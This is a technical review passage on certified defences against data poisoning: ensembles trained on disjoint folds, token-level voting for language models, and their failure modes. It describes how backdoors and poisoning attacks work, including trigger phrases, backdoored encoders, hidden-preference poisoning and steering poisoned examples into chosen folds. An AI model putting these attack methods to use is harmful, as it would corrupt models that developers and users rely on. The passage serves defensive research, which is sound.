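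The gain also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. Count with Sink improved recall by 4.7 points when at least 6% was poisoned. At 5% or less, the risk-based ensembles were on average slightly worse than the single model.

On the molecules, routing did not help. Even when the team gave the method the exact list of false labels, recall was 72.2% with either rule, compared with 79.3% for a single model. The attacks had concentrated on one or two clusters of similar molecules. Sending those examples to one fold removed most of a cluster from the other models' training data, and the dataset was too small to make up for the loss. Bena and colleagues conclude that their method helps only if the dataset is already robust enough.

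Even the small advantage on the emails may be overstated. The team set the indicators' thresholds separately for each attack, but a real developer would not know which attack to expect. The attacks' targets were also chosen using nearly the same measurements as the boundary and position indicators.

An earlier method does the opposite and keeps similar risky examples apart. Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, fit a linear classifier and give the highest risk to the examples that determine its boundary. They then remove those examples, fit the classifier again and give the next set a lower risk, for ten rounds. To form the folds, they calculate an adjusted distance between every two examples i and j,

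$$d_{ij} = \frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}{\max(r_i, r_j)},$$

where r is the risk, and look for folds in which the examples are as far apart as possible. The division by r makes risky examples seem closer together, so the method tries harder to separate them. If an attacker flips one label, the example's nearest neighbours are then in other folds, and the models trained on those neighbours can outvote the one that learned the false label.

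Mauri and colleagues trained 15 models to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker flipped labels from 1 to 7, starting with the riskiest examples.

| Flipped labels | Single model | Random split | Risky neighbours kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

The method reduced accuracy on clean data by half a percentage point and helped most when the attacker flipped between 10% and 20% of the labels. The two studies do not show whether it is better to group suspicious examples or separate them, because they used different data, attacks and measures of success. Round-robin also spreads out suspicious examples but did no better than a hash, so the benefit here probably comes from separating each example from its neighbours.

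### Why these assignments break the simple certificate

The proof for disjoint training works only if one changed example affects no more than two folds. Assigning examples to folds in turn breaks this condition, because one insertion can move every later example to a different fold.

A flipped label can also change other examples' scores by shifting the linear boundary and the class centres, which may push those examples over a threshold. Bena and colleagues rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, so one extreme example can change the scores of all the rest.

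The general certificate of Gosch and colleagues divides the ordinary one by the number of folds that one change can affect. If one change can affect all k folds, the result is at most 1/2, because the ordinary certificate is never more than k/2, so it cannot cover even one change. The ensemble may still withstand many attacks in practice, but the vote count no longer proves it. Mauri and colleagues report a "certified accuracy" for their method, but they measure it by running an attack and counting how many answers stay the same.

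A developer with some trusted data could avoid the problem by training a classifier only on those data and using it, with fixed thresholds, to score each example separately. Messages above the top threshold would go to fold 1, and a hash would assign the others. Inserting an example would then once again affect only one fold, and flipping a label would affect at most two.

### Cross-checking between clients

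In federated learning, the data are already divided among clients, and the server cannot inspect them. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) have the clients check one another's work. In each round, the server combines the clients' changes in small groups, producing one model per group. It sends each model to several clients outside the group, who test it on their own data and report the classes it gets wrong. This resembles cross-validation with clients as the folds, since each client tests a model that was not trained on that client's data in that round.

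The server then gives suspicious groups less weight in the shared model. With three checkers, one report halves a group's weight and two reports remove the group. In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. With one poisoned group out of ten, halving that group's weight reduced the attack's success rate to about 15%.

The checkers can notice such an attack even without pictures of green cars, because an attacker usually has to exaggerate the poisoned changes so that they survive the averaging. This also makes the group's model worse at ordinary tasks. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact would pass the check, as it passes ordinary cross-validation.

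The method also needs several clients with data for each class, so that someone can test that class. Malicious clients can approve one another's models. If 10 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious, Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a poisoned group gets three malicious checkers at about 0.03%, but an attacker can raise it by registering many fake clients. Even when the checks work, the method provides no certificate, because it produces one shared model instead of separate models that vote.

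## Language models trained on separate folds

Voting is simple when there are a few fixed answers, but two good answers from language models seldom match word for word. Asked for the capital of France, one model may write "Paris", another "It is Paris" and a third "The capital is Paris". A vote on whole answers counts these as three different answers with one vote each. Language models also write one token at a time, and each token affects what follows. A model that starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" will probably refuse, while one that starts with "Sure" will probably help. An attacker who changes only the first token may therefore change the whole answer.

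### Splitting the words of each text

Text classification avoids both problems, because the models take text as input but vote on a class. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of every example among the models, using a hash to assign each word to one model. Each model trains on its own words from every example, together with the example's label. The ensemble divides each new text in the same way before voting.

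Suppose a spam filter has nine models and the trigger is "copper heron". The hash sends "copper" to model 2 and "heron" to model 5, in every training message and every new one. The other seven models never receive either word, no matter how many messages the attacker poisons. The certificate is again about half the vote margin, but it is measured in trigger words instead of training examples, so an 8–1 vote withstands any trigger of up to three words. Each model receives its words in a fixed order, so unusual word order cannot serve as a trigger.

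The table compares this method with Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the examples. It shows certified accuracy against a trigger of one word.

| Task | Splitting examples, 1% poisoned | Splitting words, 1% poisoned | Splitting words, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Offensive language | 12.4% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| News topics | 0% | 75.9% | 75.0% |

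One percent of the offensive-language dataset is about 58 messages. Deep Partition Aggregation needs at least 116 folds to withstand that many poisoned messages, which leaves about 50 messages in each fold.

Splitting the words does not protect against false labels, because every model trains on a piece of every example. The certificate shows only that the answer is the same as it would be after training on the same false labels without the trigger words. With seven models, certified accuracy on offensive language fell from 56% with 10% of the messages poisoned to 22% with 30% poisoned. Pei and colleagues put the false labels on randomly chosen messages in these tests, and an attacker who chose the messages carefully might do more damage.

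Each model also gets very little of each text. The offensive-language messages average 14 words, so each of seven models gets about two. That may be enough to recognise an insult, but not to continue a sentence. Accuracy on this dataset rose from 81% to 91% in a variant that keeps the word order and gives every model the whole text when classifying, but this variant has no certificate. Pei and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential.

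### Voting on one token at a time

An ensemble that writes text has to split the training examples into folds. Targeted Partition Aggregation, a method from February 2026, fine-tunes a copy of the starting model on each fold and has the copies vote on every token. All the copies then continue from the winning token, including those that voted for a different one. If "Paris" wins the first vote, a copy that would have written "It is Paris" has to continue from "Paris", so all the copies are extending the same answer.

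The method offers two kinds of guarantee. An answer is stable under m changes to the training data if no such changes can alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no such changes can make the ensemble produce a harmful output that the developer specified in advance, even if they can alter the answer in other ways.

For stability, the ordinary certificate applies to each token in turn. As long as the earlier tokens stay the same, every model continues from the same text, so only models with poisoned folds can change their votes on the next token. The certificate for the whole answer is the lowest of its tokens' certificates. If three tokens have certificates of 7, 4 and 6, the answer withstands four changes to the training data. A single close vote between "big" and "large" can therefore reduce the certificate of a long answer to zero. The votes must also be repeatable, so a developer who lets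 the models choose tokens at random must fix the random seed.

### Ruling out a harmful token

Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request. Nine choose "Sorry", seven choose "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), four choose "That" and none chooses "Sure". If only two models switched from "Sorry" to "I", the winning token would change, but the reply would still be a refusal. If the developer names "Sure" as the harmful token, what matters is how many votes an attacker must change to make "Sure" win.

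The attacker does best by always taking votes from whichever token is ahead:

| Models compromised | "Sorry" | "I" | "That" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker can make "Sure" win by compromising six models. With five, "Sure" has five votes and the other three tokens have 15 between them, so at least one of them has five or more. If "Sure" loses ties, the vote withstands five changes. Comparing only "Sorry" with "Sure" would give a certificate of four, since switching five votes turns 9–0 into 4–5. The full count gives a larger certificate because the attacker also has to overtake "I".

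In general, let $n_t$ be the number of votes for the harmful token and $n_c$ the number for any other token c. The attacker needs the smallest m for which

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\bigl(0,\; n_c - (n_t + m - 1)\bigr) \le m .$$

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must take away to put every other token behind the harmful one, and the right side is the number the attacker controls. The certificate is m − 1.

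For a harmful sentence, the developer repeats this calculation at each token, assuming the ensemble has already written the harmful text up to that point. This is stricter than necessary, because the ensemble won't produce the sentence if the attacker loses the vote on even one token.

Validity covers only the outputs on the developer's list, so ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out the same advice in other words. The guarantee is most useful when the developer can list every harmful output, such as the wrong choices among a fixed set of software tools.

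### Voting on whole phrases

Token-by-token voting is slow because every model has to wait for the others after each token. Instead, each model can generate several tokens alone before the ensemble votes on the complete phrases. The same certificates apply, with each possible phrase treated as a class.

Voting on whole phrases can split the vote among similar answers. Suppose eight of 20 models would write "I cannot", seven "I won't" and five "Sorry, but". The vote is 8–7–5, so changing one model can change the winner, and the certificate is zero. If the models vote on one word at a time, "I" wins the first vote 15–5. The five models that preferred "Sorry" then have to continue from "I". If they all choose "cannot", it wins the second vote 13–7. "I cannot" then withstands changes to any three models, provided the winner doesn't lose ties.

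A vote on phrases can also be more robust than a vote on the first word. If ten models would write "I cannot", five "Sorry, but" and five "Sorry, no", the vote on the first word is tied at 10–10. The vote on phrases is 10–5–5, and "I cannot" still wins if any two models change their votes, because the "Sorry" votes are split between two phrases.

In tests with five-token phrases, the validity guarantees were similar to those from token-by-token voting and took about a fifth of the computation to check. Stability increased later in the answers because the models tended to end up with the same stock refusal. The method's designers think the small folds strengthened this effect, since each model had little data to learn from. A high certificate can therefore mean that the models agree on an unhelpful answer.

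### Five hundred models that choose a tool

The largest experiment concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. For each request, the model had to pick the right tool out of 150. The team split 50,000 training examples into 500 folds of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on each fold. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so 500 copies are practical to train and store. Setting up the whole ensemble took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

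The team counted every tool except the ensemble's choice as a harmful output. The median certificate was 249, which they interpret to mean that changing the choice would take at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the dataset. The maximum certificate with 500 votes is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous on a typical request.

The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the starting model without fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy, because it doesn't include a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples.

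The starting model could already interpret the requests, which helps explain why the models agreed so often after training on only 100 examples each. Shared image features similarly let a classifier learn from 50 labels. The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data, so it depends on trusting the starting model.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate each response. One graphics processor took 150 seconds to run all 500 models one after another for a single response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the starting model. With enough processors, the models can run at the same time and reduce the delay to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation stays the same.

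The team also tried fine-tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 are then identical in every copy, so their output only has to be computed once. This made responses up to 5.9 times faster, or about 25 seconds on one processor, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. Narang and colleagues' consensus distillation avoids the computation of running many copies by training one final model, but it has no certificate.

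### Twenty models trained on human preferences

The team also split Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, into 20 folds and trained three small language models on each. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the answer's first token was certified as stable. The run-off is the second round of voting from *Run-Off Election*.

| Starting model | One change, plain vote | One change, run-off | Nine changes, plain vote | Nine changes, run-off |
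|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% | 100% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 100% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 91.8% | 100% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

With 20 models, a plain vote withstands nine changes only if at least 19 of them agree.

The certified text is short. With a plain vote, an average of about six tokens were stable against one change, and half a token or less against nine. With a run-off, the average was about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine.

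Validity was easier to guarantee than stability. For each prompt, the team used the unsafe answer in the dataset as the output to rule out. With five changes to the training data, the ensembles were guaranteed not to start with the unsafe answer's first token for 96% to 99% of the prompts, while the first token was stable for only 45% to 70%. Even when the team supplied the beginning of the unsafe answer, the guarantee against continuing it lasted an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one change, and eight or nine tokens with nine changes.

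The advantage shrinks as the attacker makes more changes. With nine changes, the share of prompts with a guarantee for the first token fell to between 26% and 55%. An attacker who controls nine votes can cast them all for one harmful token, so nearly all of the other 11 models have to agree on a different token. A collective certificate for batches of 100 prompts raised the guaranteed share to at least 92%, but it didn't show which prompts were safe. None of these figures measures how helpful the answers were.

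### An attack on a tenth of the preferences

The team also tested the 20-model ensembles against a real backdoor. The attack, from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), adds "What do you think?" to the end of a prompt and rewrites the preferred answer to mention a chosen name or subject, such as Tesla. A model trained on enough of these pairs brings up Tesla whenever a prompt ends with that question. The success rate is how much more often the answers mention the target than those of a model trained on clean data.

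The attacker poisoned 10% of the 160,800 training pairs, which is about 16,000 pairs, or 800 in each fold. An ensemble of 20 models can certify an answer against at most ten changes to the data, so the proof does not guarantee any protection against an attack this large.

The ensemble nevertheless resisted the attack much better than one model trained on all the data. In its most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time against a single OLMo model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. For Qwen on the subject of immigration, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. The rate fell in all 24 combinations of model, target and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens).

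### Did the vote do it, or the smaller training sets?

This comparison introduced voting and cut each model's training data to a twentieth at the same time. Each fold model also trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000, to keep the total amount of training equal. Each fold model therefore trained on each of its examples about as often as the single model did, but made far fewer updates.

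Voting alone could explain a large drop. Suppose all 20 models have learned the backdoor equally well, and each has an independent 30% chance of outputting "Tesla" as the next token. If the alternative is always the same token, "Tesla" gets a majority only about 2% of the time. But voting strengthens any behaviour that most of the models are more likely than not to show. If each model's chance is 60%, "Tesla" gets a majority about 76% of the time.

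This matters because the attack never reached 50% against a single model, and stronger triggers exist. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the same dataset, the trigger "What do you think?" succeeded only 5.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B, while the single word "SUDO" succeeded 96.6% of the time. If the fold models learned a trigger that well, a vote among them would not remove it.

It is unclear whether smaller folds would stop the models from learning the poisoned behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, fewer than 100 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor, and each fold here had about 800. Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the attack's effect rises linearly with the poisoned share of the data. On Llama 3 8B, each extra percentage point made mentions of Tesla about four times as frequent. A random split leaves that share unchanged, so this relationship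 gives no reason to expect a weaker attack either. However, Fu and colleagues changed the number and the share of poisoned pairs together, and did not test smaller datasets with the same share.

These results suggest that the vote provided much of the protection, but the published comparison has no control that could confirm this or rule it out. Attacking a single fold model without a vote would show the effect of less data and training. Another useful control would be a vote among 20 models, each trained on all the data with a different random seed. If that ensemble resisted the attack as well as the one trained on separate folds, the split would have contributed little in this case.

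### What would change in pretraining

The experiments show that splitting the fine-tuning data can work for models with one to four billion parameters, with useful certificates when the task has a limited set of answers. They do not cover pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, every fold model starts from the same pretrained model and so already has that knowledge. A developer who also distrusts the pretraining text can't use a shared starting model and has to pretrain a separate one on each fold.

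A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Divided into ten folds, that text is enough for ten models with 1.3 billion parameters each. Training all ten would take about a tenth of the computation needed to train the single large model, and running them together would take about as much as running the large one. The drawback is lower quality, because if most of the small models cannot solve a problem that the large one can, a vote among them will not solve it either. Keeping each model at 13 billion parameters would multiply the computation needed to run the ensemble by ten, and each model would still have only a tenth of the text to learn from.

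The folds also have to stay independent throughout the process. Models that vote on tokens need the same vocabulary, which developers usually compute from the training text. A poisoned document could then affect every model through the vocabulary, unless developers fix the vocabulary in advance or compute it from trusted text. Filters trained on the whole collection to choose which documents to keep create the same problem. Developers would also have to split any fine-tuning data and use each fold for only one of the pretrained models.

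Even with all this in place, ten models could certify an answer against at most five poisoned documents, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Protection in practice could be much greater, depending on how easily the smaller models trained on each fold learn the backdoor. Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity to corrupted text varied with a model's size and training length, so a developer would have to measure how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs in models similar to the fold models in both respects, not in one large model.

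## Where the protection fails

Models trained on disjoint folds usually still share something, such as a starting model, a feature extractor, the training settings or the code that prepares the data. An attacker who can influence a shared part may change all the models together, in which case the vote can't correct them.

### Components that all the models share

Levine and Feizi corrected a mild case of this failure in image code that rescaled every fold's pixels using constants from the whole training set. With 50,000 photographs, one inserted picture can move the average brightness by at most 1/50,000 of the full range. That would hardly ever change an answer, and Levine and Feizi call the error minor. But one insertion slightly changes all the models, so the proof no longer covers even a single insertion.

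The same error can do real damage when values have no upper limit. Suppose a spam filter uses the length of each message, and the lengths of its 1,000 training messages have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 200 characters. Every fold model divides lengths by the standard deviation of the whole dataset. An attacker then inserts one message of ten million characters, which raises the standard deviation to about 316,000. Messages of 300 and 700 characters used to be two units apart, but are now about a thousandth of a unit apart. Length becomes almost useless to every model, although only one trained on the long message. Computing the standard deviation separately within each fold confines the damage to that model.

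The protection can fail when all the classifiers share a pretrained model. Many image classifiers use an encoder, a pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of features. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoored encoder that gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as an ordinary picture of the attacker's chosen class. A classifier that has learned to recognise that class from clean data then assigns the triggered picture to it. Fifty classifiers that share this encoder could all make this mistake, even if each was trained on a clean fold. The vote would be 50–0, and the wrong answer would receive the largest possible certificate. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only changes to the data in the folds.

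The attacker may release a backdoored encoder or, as *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) describes, add pictures containing the trigger to the data that someone else uses for pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposed fine-tuning the encoder as a remedy. Attacks on encoders normally assume that the user keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the classifier, but in practice users often fine-tune the encoder too. Fine-tuning every layer cut the success rate of one older attack from 99% to 0%.

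Training on separate folds doesn't work against a newer attack, which Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) describe in *Poison-then-Hide*. The backdoor is inactive in the released encoder and becomes active after the user fine-tunes the whole network on clean data, with success rates of up to 97%. In one test, the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of aerial photographs, and the user fine-tuned it on clean data to classify a different collection. When the trigger was present, the model labelled 87% of the photographs of other places as car parks, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack. The team also tested seven defences. Six either couldn't reliably remove the backdoor without substantially reducing performance or stopped working after further clean fine-tuning, and the seventh works only for one family of encoders.

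The attacker has to anticipate the user's task and the class to attack, and *Poison-then-Hide* does not claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks. The paper does not test ensembles, but each user in its experiments fine-tuned a backdoored model on their own clean data, as would happen with each fold. In the test with aerial photographs, the attack's success rate varied little over five runs with different random seeds, so fold models would probably agree on many of the wrong answers. However, folds are smaller than ordinary fine-tuning datasets, and it is unclear whether less fine-tuning would activate the backdoor as fully.

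A developer can depend less on any one starting model by using several. Suppose three suppliers' models are the starting points for 17, 17 and 16 of 50 folds, and the vote is 45–5. To allow for one bad supplier, the developer assumes that 17 of the winning votes switch, which leaves 28–22. The certificate is then 3 instead of 20, if the winner also wins ties. Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent. Different companies' models could have learned the same backdoor if they were pretrained on the same web pages.

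### Poison in most of the folds

The vote still fails if most of the models learn the same backdoor from their own folds, even if the models have nothing in common. How suddenly it fails depends on whether the attacker can choose which folds the poisoned examples go into. The table uses the earlier example of ten fold models that each learn a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents.

| Poisoned documents | Models compromised if the attacker chooses the folds | Average number compromised if documents fall at random |
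|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 6 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,300 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2,400 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 2,600 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2,700 | 10 | 9.1 |

An attacker who can choose which fold each poisoned document goes into gains one vote for every 250 documents. If the documents are assigned at random, 2,000 of them put only about 200 in each fold, and no model learns the backdoor. Another 600 are enough to compromise most of the ensemble. A developer who tested every model for the backdoor at 2,000 documents would find nothing, even though the ensemble was close to failing. Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, so the ensemble would fail more gradually.

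Levine and Feizi's hash for images is the sum of the pixel values, which lets an attacker choose an image's fold. With ten folds, making one pixel one step brighter moves the image to the next fold. Nine steps are enough to reach any fold, and a pixel typically has 256 levels of brightness, so nobody would notice the change. A more complicated hash doesn't prevent this if it is public, because the attacker can try small variations of an example until one falls in the right fold, which takes about ten attempts on average.

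A secret hash makes the attack harder. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) describes the hash in Deep Partition Aggregation as secret, although it is a sum of pixel values that anyone can compute. A developer can keep the folds secret by mixing a private random number, the same for every example, into a stronger hash. The attacker's documents then fall into folds at random, which raises the number needed in the table from 1,500 to about 2,500. Secrecy does not raise the certificate, and it gives no protection against an insider who knows the private number.

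The certificate does not show how many insertions would make the vote fail. With ten models it can cover at most five, far fewer than the 1,500 in the table. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* attributes part of this low limit to the assumption that one poisoned example can take over a fold, since the harm that inserted examples do there depends on the task. For attacks of between five and 1,500 insertions, the developer has no proof and must rely on experiments.

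### When a large share of the data is poisoned

A random split gives every fold about the same share of poisoned examples as the whole dataset, so it does little against attacks that depend on that share. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, first published February 2026) describes such an attack, which also gives filters little to detect. It makes a language model favour a chosen person, country or religion by training it on ordinary prompts with short, harmless-looking answers that do not openly mention the target. In most of the experiments, all of the answers were poisoned.

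The team asked the trained models to name their favourites in 50 differently worded questions. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it after training on poisoned data. For comparison, the first column of results is for data with a random tenth removed.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
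|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even with a full description of the attack and its target, the filtering model flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples. None of the eleven defences applied to the data stopped the attack consistently. One was a classifier trained on other poisoned examples with the same four targets, which a real defender would not have. It stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

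Draganov and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as much effect as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. By contrast, the backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed a roughly fixed number of documents. A reader's comment on the Draganov team's blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, suggests the same explanation as for corrupted text, that clean examples counteract a general change in a model's behaviour but not its response to a rare trigger.

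Splitting a dataset into two random halves changes the numbers in the same way as that comparison, so each half would probably produce a model about as biased as one trained on everything. Splitting the team's full dataset of 52,000 examples into ten folds would put about 5,200 in each. In a test with Google's Gemma 3, 5,000 poisoned examples made the model name Catholicism more than half the time on open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time on more restrictive prompts. The models trained on these folds might therefore learn the preference strongly or weakly, depending on the data.

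A vote could even strengthen the preference. Suppose 20 fold models each have a 40% chance of naming Catholicism as their favourite religion and a 15% chance of naming each of four others. On average, Catholicism gets eight votes and each of the others gets three, so Catholicism usually wins. If the remaining 60% all went to one other religion, the vote would usually suppress the bias. Very small folds might also help, because 100 examples may be too few for a model to learn such a faint pattern. These conclusions are inferred from related results, since none of the eleven defences was a vote over separate folds and the combination appears to be untested.

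Splitting the data by source would confine the poisoned examples to one model if they all came from one supplier. The closest evidence is a test of Narang and colleagues' consensus method, which kept little or none of two hidden preferences for animals, but each preference came from only one of the two sources. If most of the sources carried the same preference, the consensus would include it.

Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well as its data. When they questioned models that always favoured Reagan, an automated judge flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

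### Rare classes and unusual inputs

Certified accuracy is an average, so it can be high even when some inputs have almost no protection. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 photographs in ten classes includes only 100 of one class, and a hash divides the photographs among 250 folds. About 168 of the folds then contain no photograph of the rare class, and the models trained on those folds can't vote for it.

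If the other 82 models all recognise a new photograph of that class and the 168 split their votes evenly among the nine other classes, the right answer wins by 82 votes to about 19. Its certificate is 31, compared with a maximum of 125 for a common class. If half of the 168 models instead choose the same similar-looking class, the right answer loses by 84 votes to 82 without any attack. When the rare class makes up 1% of the test set, misclassifying every example of it lowers certified accuracy by at most one percentage point.

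Unusual examples of common classes can have the same problem. The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 43 kinds of sign, so with 100 folds each model sees about nine pictures of each kind on average. The lighting varies widely, and a fold may contain no picture of a particular sign in poor light. Levine and Feizi evened out the contrast of the pictures before training. With 50 folds, this raised accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median certificate from 20 to 23. The improvement was much greater with 100 folds, which they attribute to each fold missing more lighting conditions.

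The papers report certified accuracy only for whole test sets, not for each class. A developer can calculate it for each class from the same votes, but the estimate is rough for a class with only 20 test pictures.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) has related evidence about a rare class. Its certificates bound the effect of poisoned data on the training of a single model, without using a vote. In one experiment, a model that had learned three of four classes of retinal scan was then trained on the rarest class, scans showing deposits called drusen, with data that might be poisoned. If an attacker could mislabel 600 scans, about 20% of the drusen scans in each training batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before this extra training, so the certificate no longer guaranteed any benefit from it. If the attacker could slightly alter the images instead, about 500 were enough.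 The experiment does not compare this with poisoning a common class, so it can't show how much of the weakness is due to rarity.

An attacker who can choose which input to target will look for one with a narrow voting margin. With 50 folds, Levine and Feizi's method classified 70% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but certified only 46% against ten changes to the training data. About 24 in every 100 photographs were classified correctly but lacked that guarantee. An attacker who cannot see the votes could train a similar ensemble on similar data to estimate which inputs have the narrowest margins.

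The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of the rare class or use fewer, larger folds. Spreading the rare examples evenly across the folds would give more models a chance to learn from them, but the simple certificate would no longer hold. A developer can also have a person review answers with low certificates, which is practical for medical scans but not for a filter that handles millions of messages.

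### Triggers in the input

To use a backdoor, an attacker also has to alter the input. *BagFlip* distinguishes between certificates that cover this alteration and those that do not. Let A(D, x) be the answer to input x after training on dataset D. An ordinary certificate proves that

$$A(D', x) = A(D, x)$$

for every dataset D′ within the certified distance. A joint certificate proves that

$$A(D', x') = A(D, x)$$

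for every such dataset and every altered input x′ that the attacker is allowed to make from x.

An ordinary certificate can still protect an input that already contains a trigger, as with the scam containing "copper heron". *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) uses it in this way, where x is the input including its trigger. But the certificate does not rule out that altering the input changed its classification. An attacker might pad a scam with so many ordinary words that even models trained on clean data classify it as legitimate, and this wrong answer could have a large certificate.

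To cover both kinds of change, BagFlip trains many models on small random samples of the data, as in bagging, and randomly changes some of the features in the training examples and in each new input. Suppose a picture has only black and white pixels, each with a 20% chance of flipping, and the models classify 95% of the resulting noisy copies correctly. If the attacker changes one pixel from black to white, the share of noisy copies in which that pixel is white rises from 20% to 80%. In the worst case, all the wrong answers come from those copies, so the share of wrong answers also quadruples, from 5% to 20%. The right answer still wins with at least 80%. If the attacker changes two pixels, the guaranteed share for the right answer falls to 35%, which is no longer a majority.

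This explains why BagFlip's guarantees cover only very small triggers. In the 2022 tests, the attacker could change one pixel in each poisoned image and in the input. On handwritten 0s and 1s, BagFlip certified 84.6% of the test images even when the attacker had altered 3% of the training images. On two classes from CIFAR-10, it certified 29.2% when the attacker had altered 0.2%. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and the malware dataset EMBER, it could withstand almost no altered training examples, because models for those tasks tolerate much less noise. It could still provide certificates on Contagio, the other malware dataset in the tests.

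Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, replaced random samples and noise with disjoint folds and a separate check of each model. For every new input, an existing verification method tries to prove that the model's answer will stay the same under all allowed alterations, such as changes to any three features. If it finds no proof, the model abstains. Let $N_1$ be the number of votes for the winning class, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. The answer then withstands

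$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions in the training data together with any allowed alteration of the input. The correction t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 32 of 50 models classify a file as malware, 6 classify it as harmless and 12 abstain. If malware wins ties, the certificate is (32 − 6 − 12)/2 = 7. All 12 abstentions are subtracted because an altered version of the file might make all 12 models vote "harmless".

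In PECAN's main test against a real backdoor, from 2023, the attacker altered 0.1% of 600,000 training files and changed up to three of the 2,351 features of each piece of malware. The ensembles had 3,000 folds and gave an answer only if its certificate covered all the poisoned files.

| Defence | Altered malware accepted as harmless | Altered malware detected | No answer on altered malware | Unaltered files classified correctly |
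|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Vote over disjoint folds | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| One model with verified inputs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, forced to answer | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |

The ordinary vote accepted a third of the malware with certificates that covered every poisoned file. By Levine and Feizi's theorem, those answers would have been the same if the attacker had not poisoned the training data. The three altered features must therefore have caused these errors without a backdoor, and no certificate for training data can prevent that.

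PECAN keeps the attack's success rate low mostly by abstaining. It gave no answer for 68% of the altered malware, and when it had to answer for every file, the attack succeeded 25.5% of the time. Verifying the inputs also helped more than splitting the data, since a single model with verified inputs already reduced the attack's success rate to 6.6%. Adding the folds reduced it by another 4.4 percentage points but lowered the share of unaltered files classified correctly from 62% to 42%.

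Zhang and colleagues found that PECAN reduced the average success rate of attacks on images from 90.2% to 0.7% when the trigger was a small patch. On handwritten digits, the ordinary vote did just as well as PECAN. On two classes of photograph, 6.2% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary vote and 0.9% against PECAN, but PECAN gave no answer for about 77% of the photographs containing the trigger.

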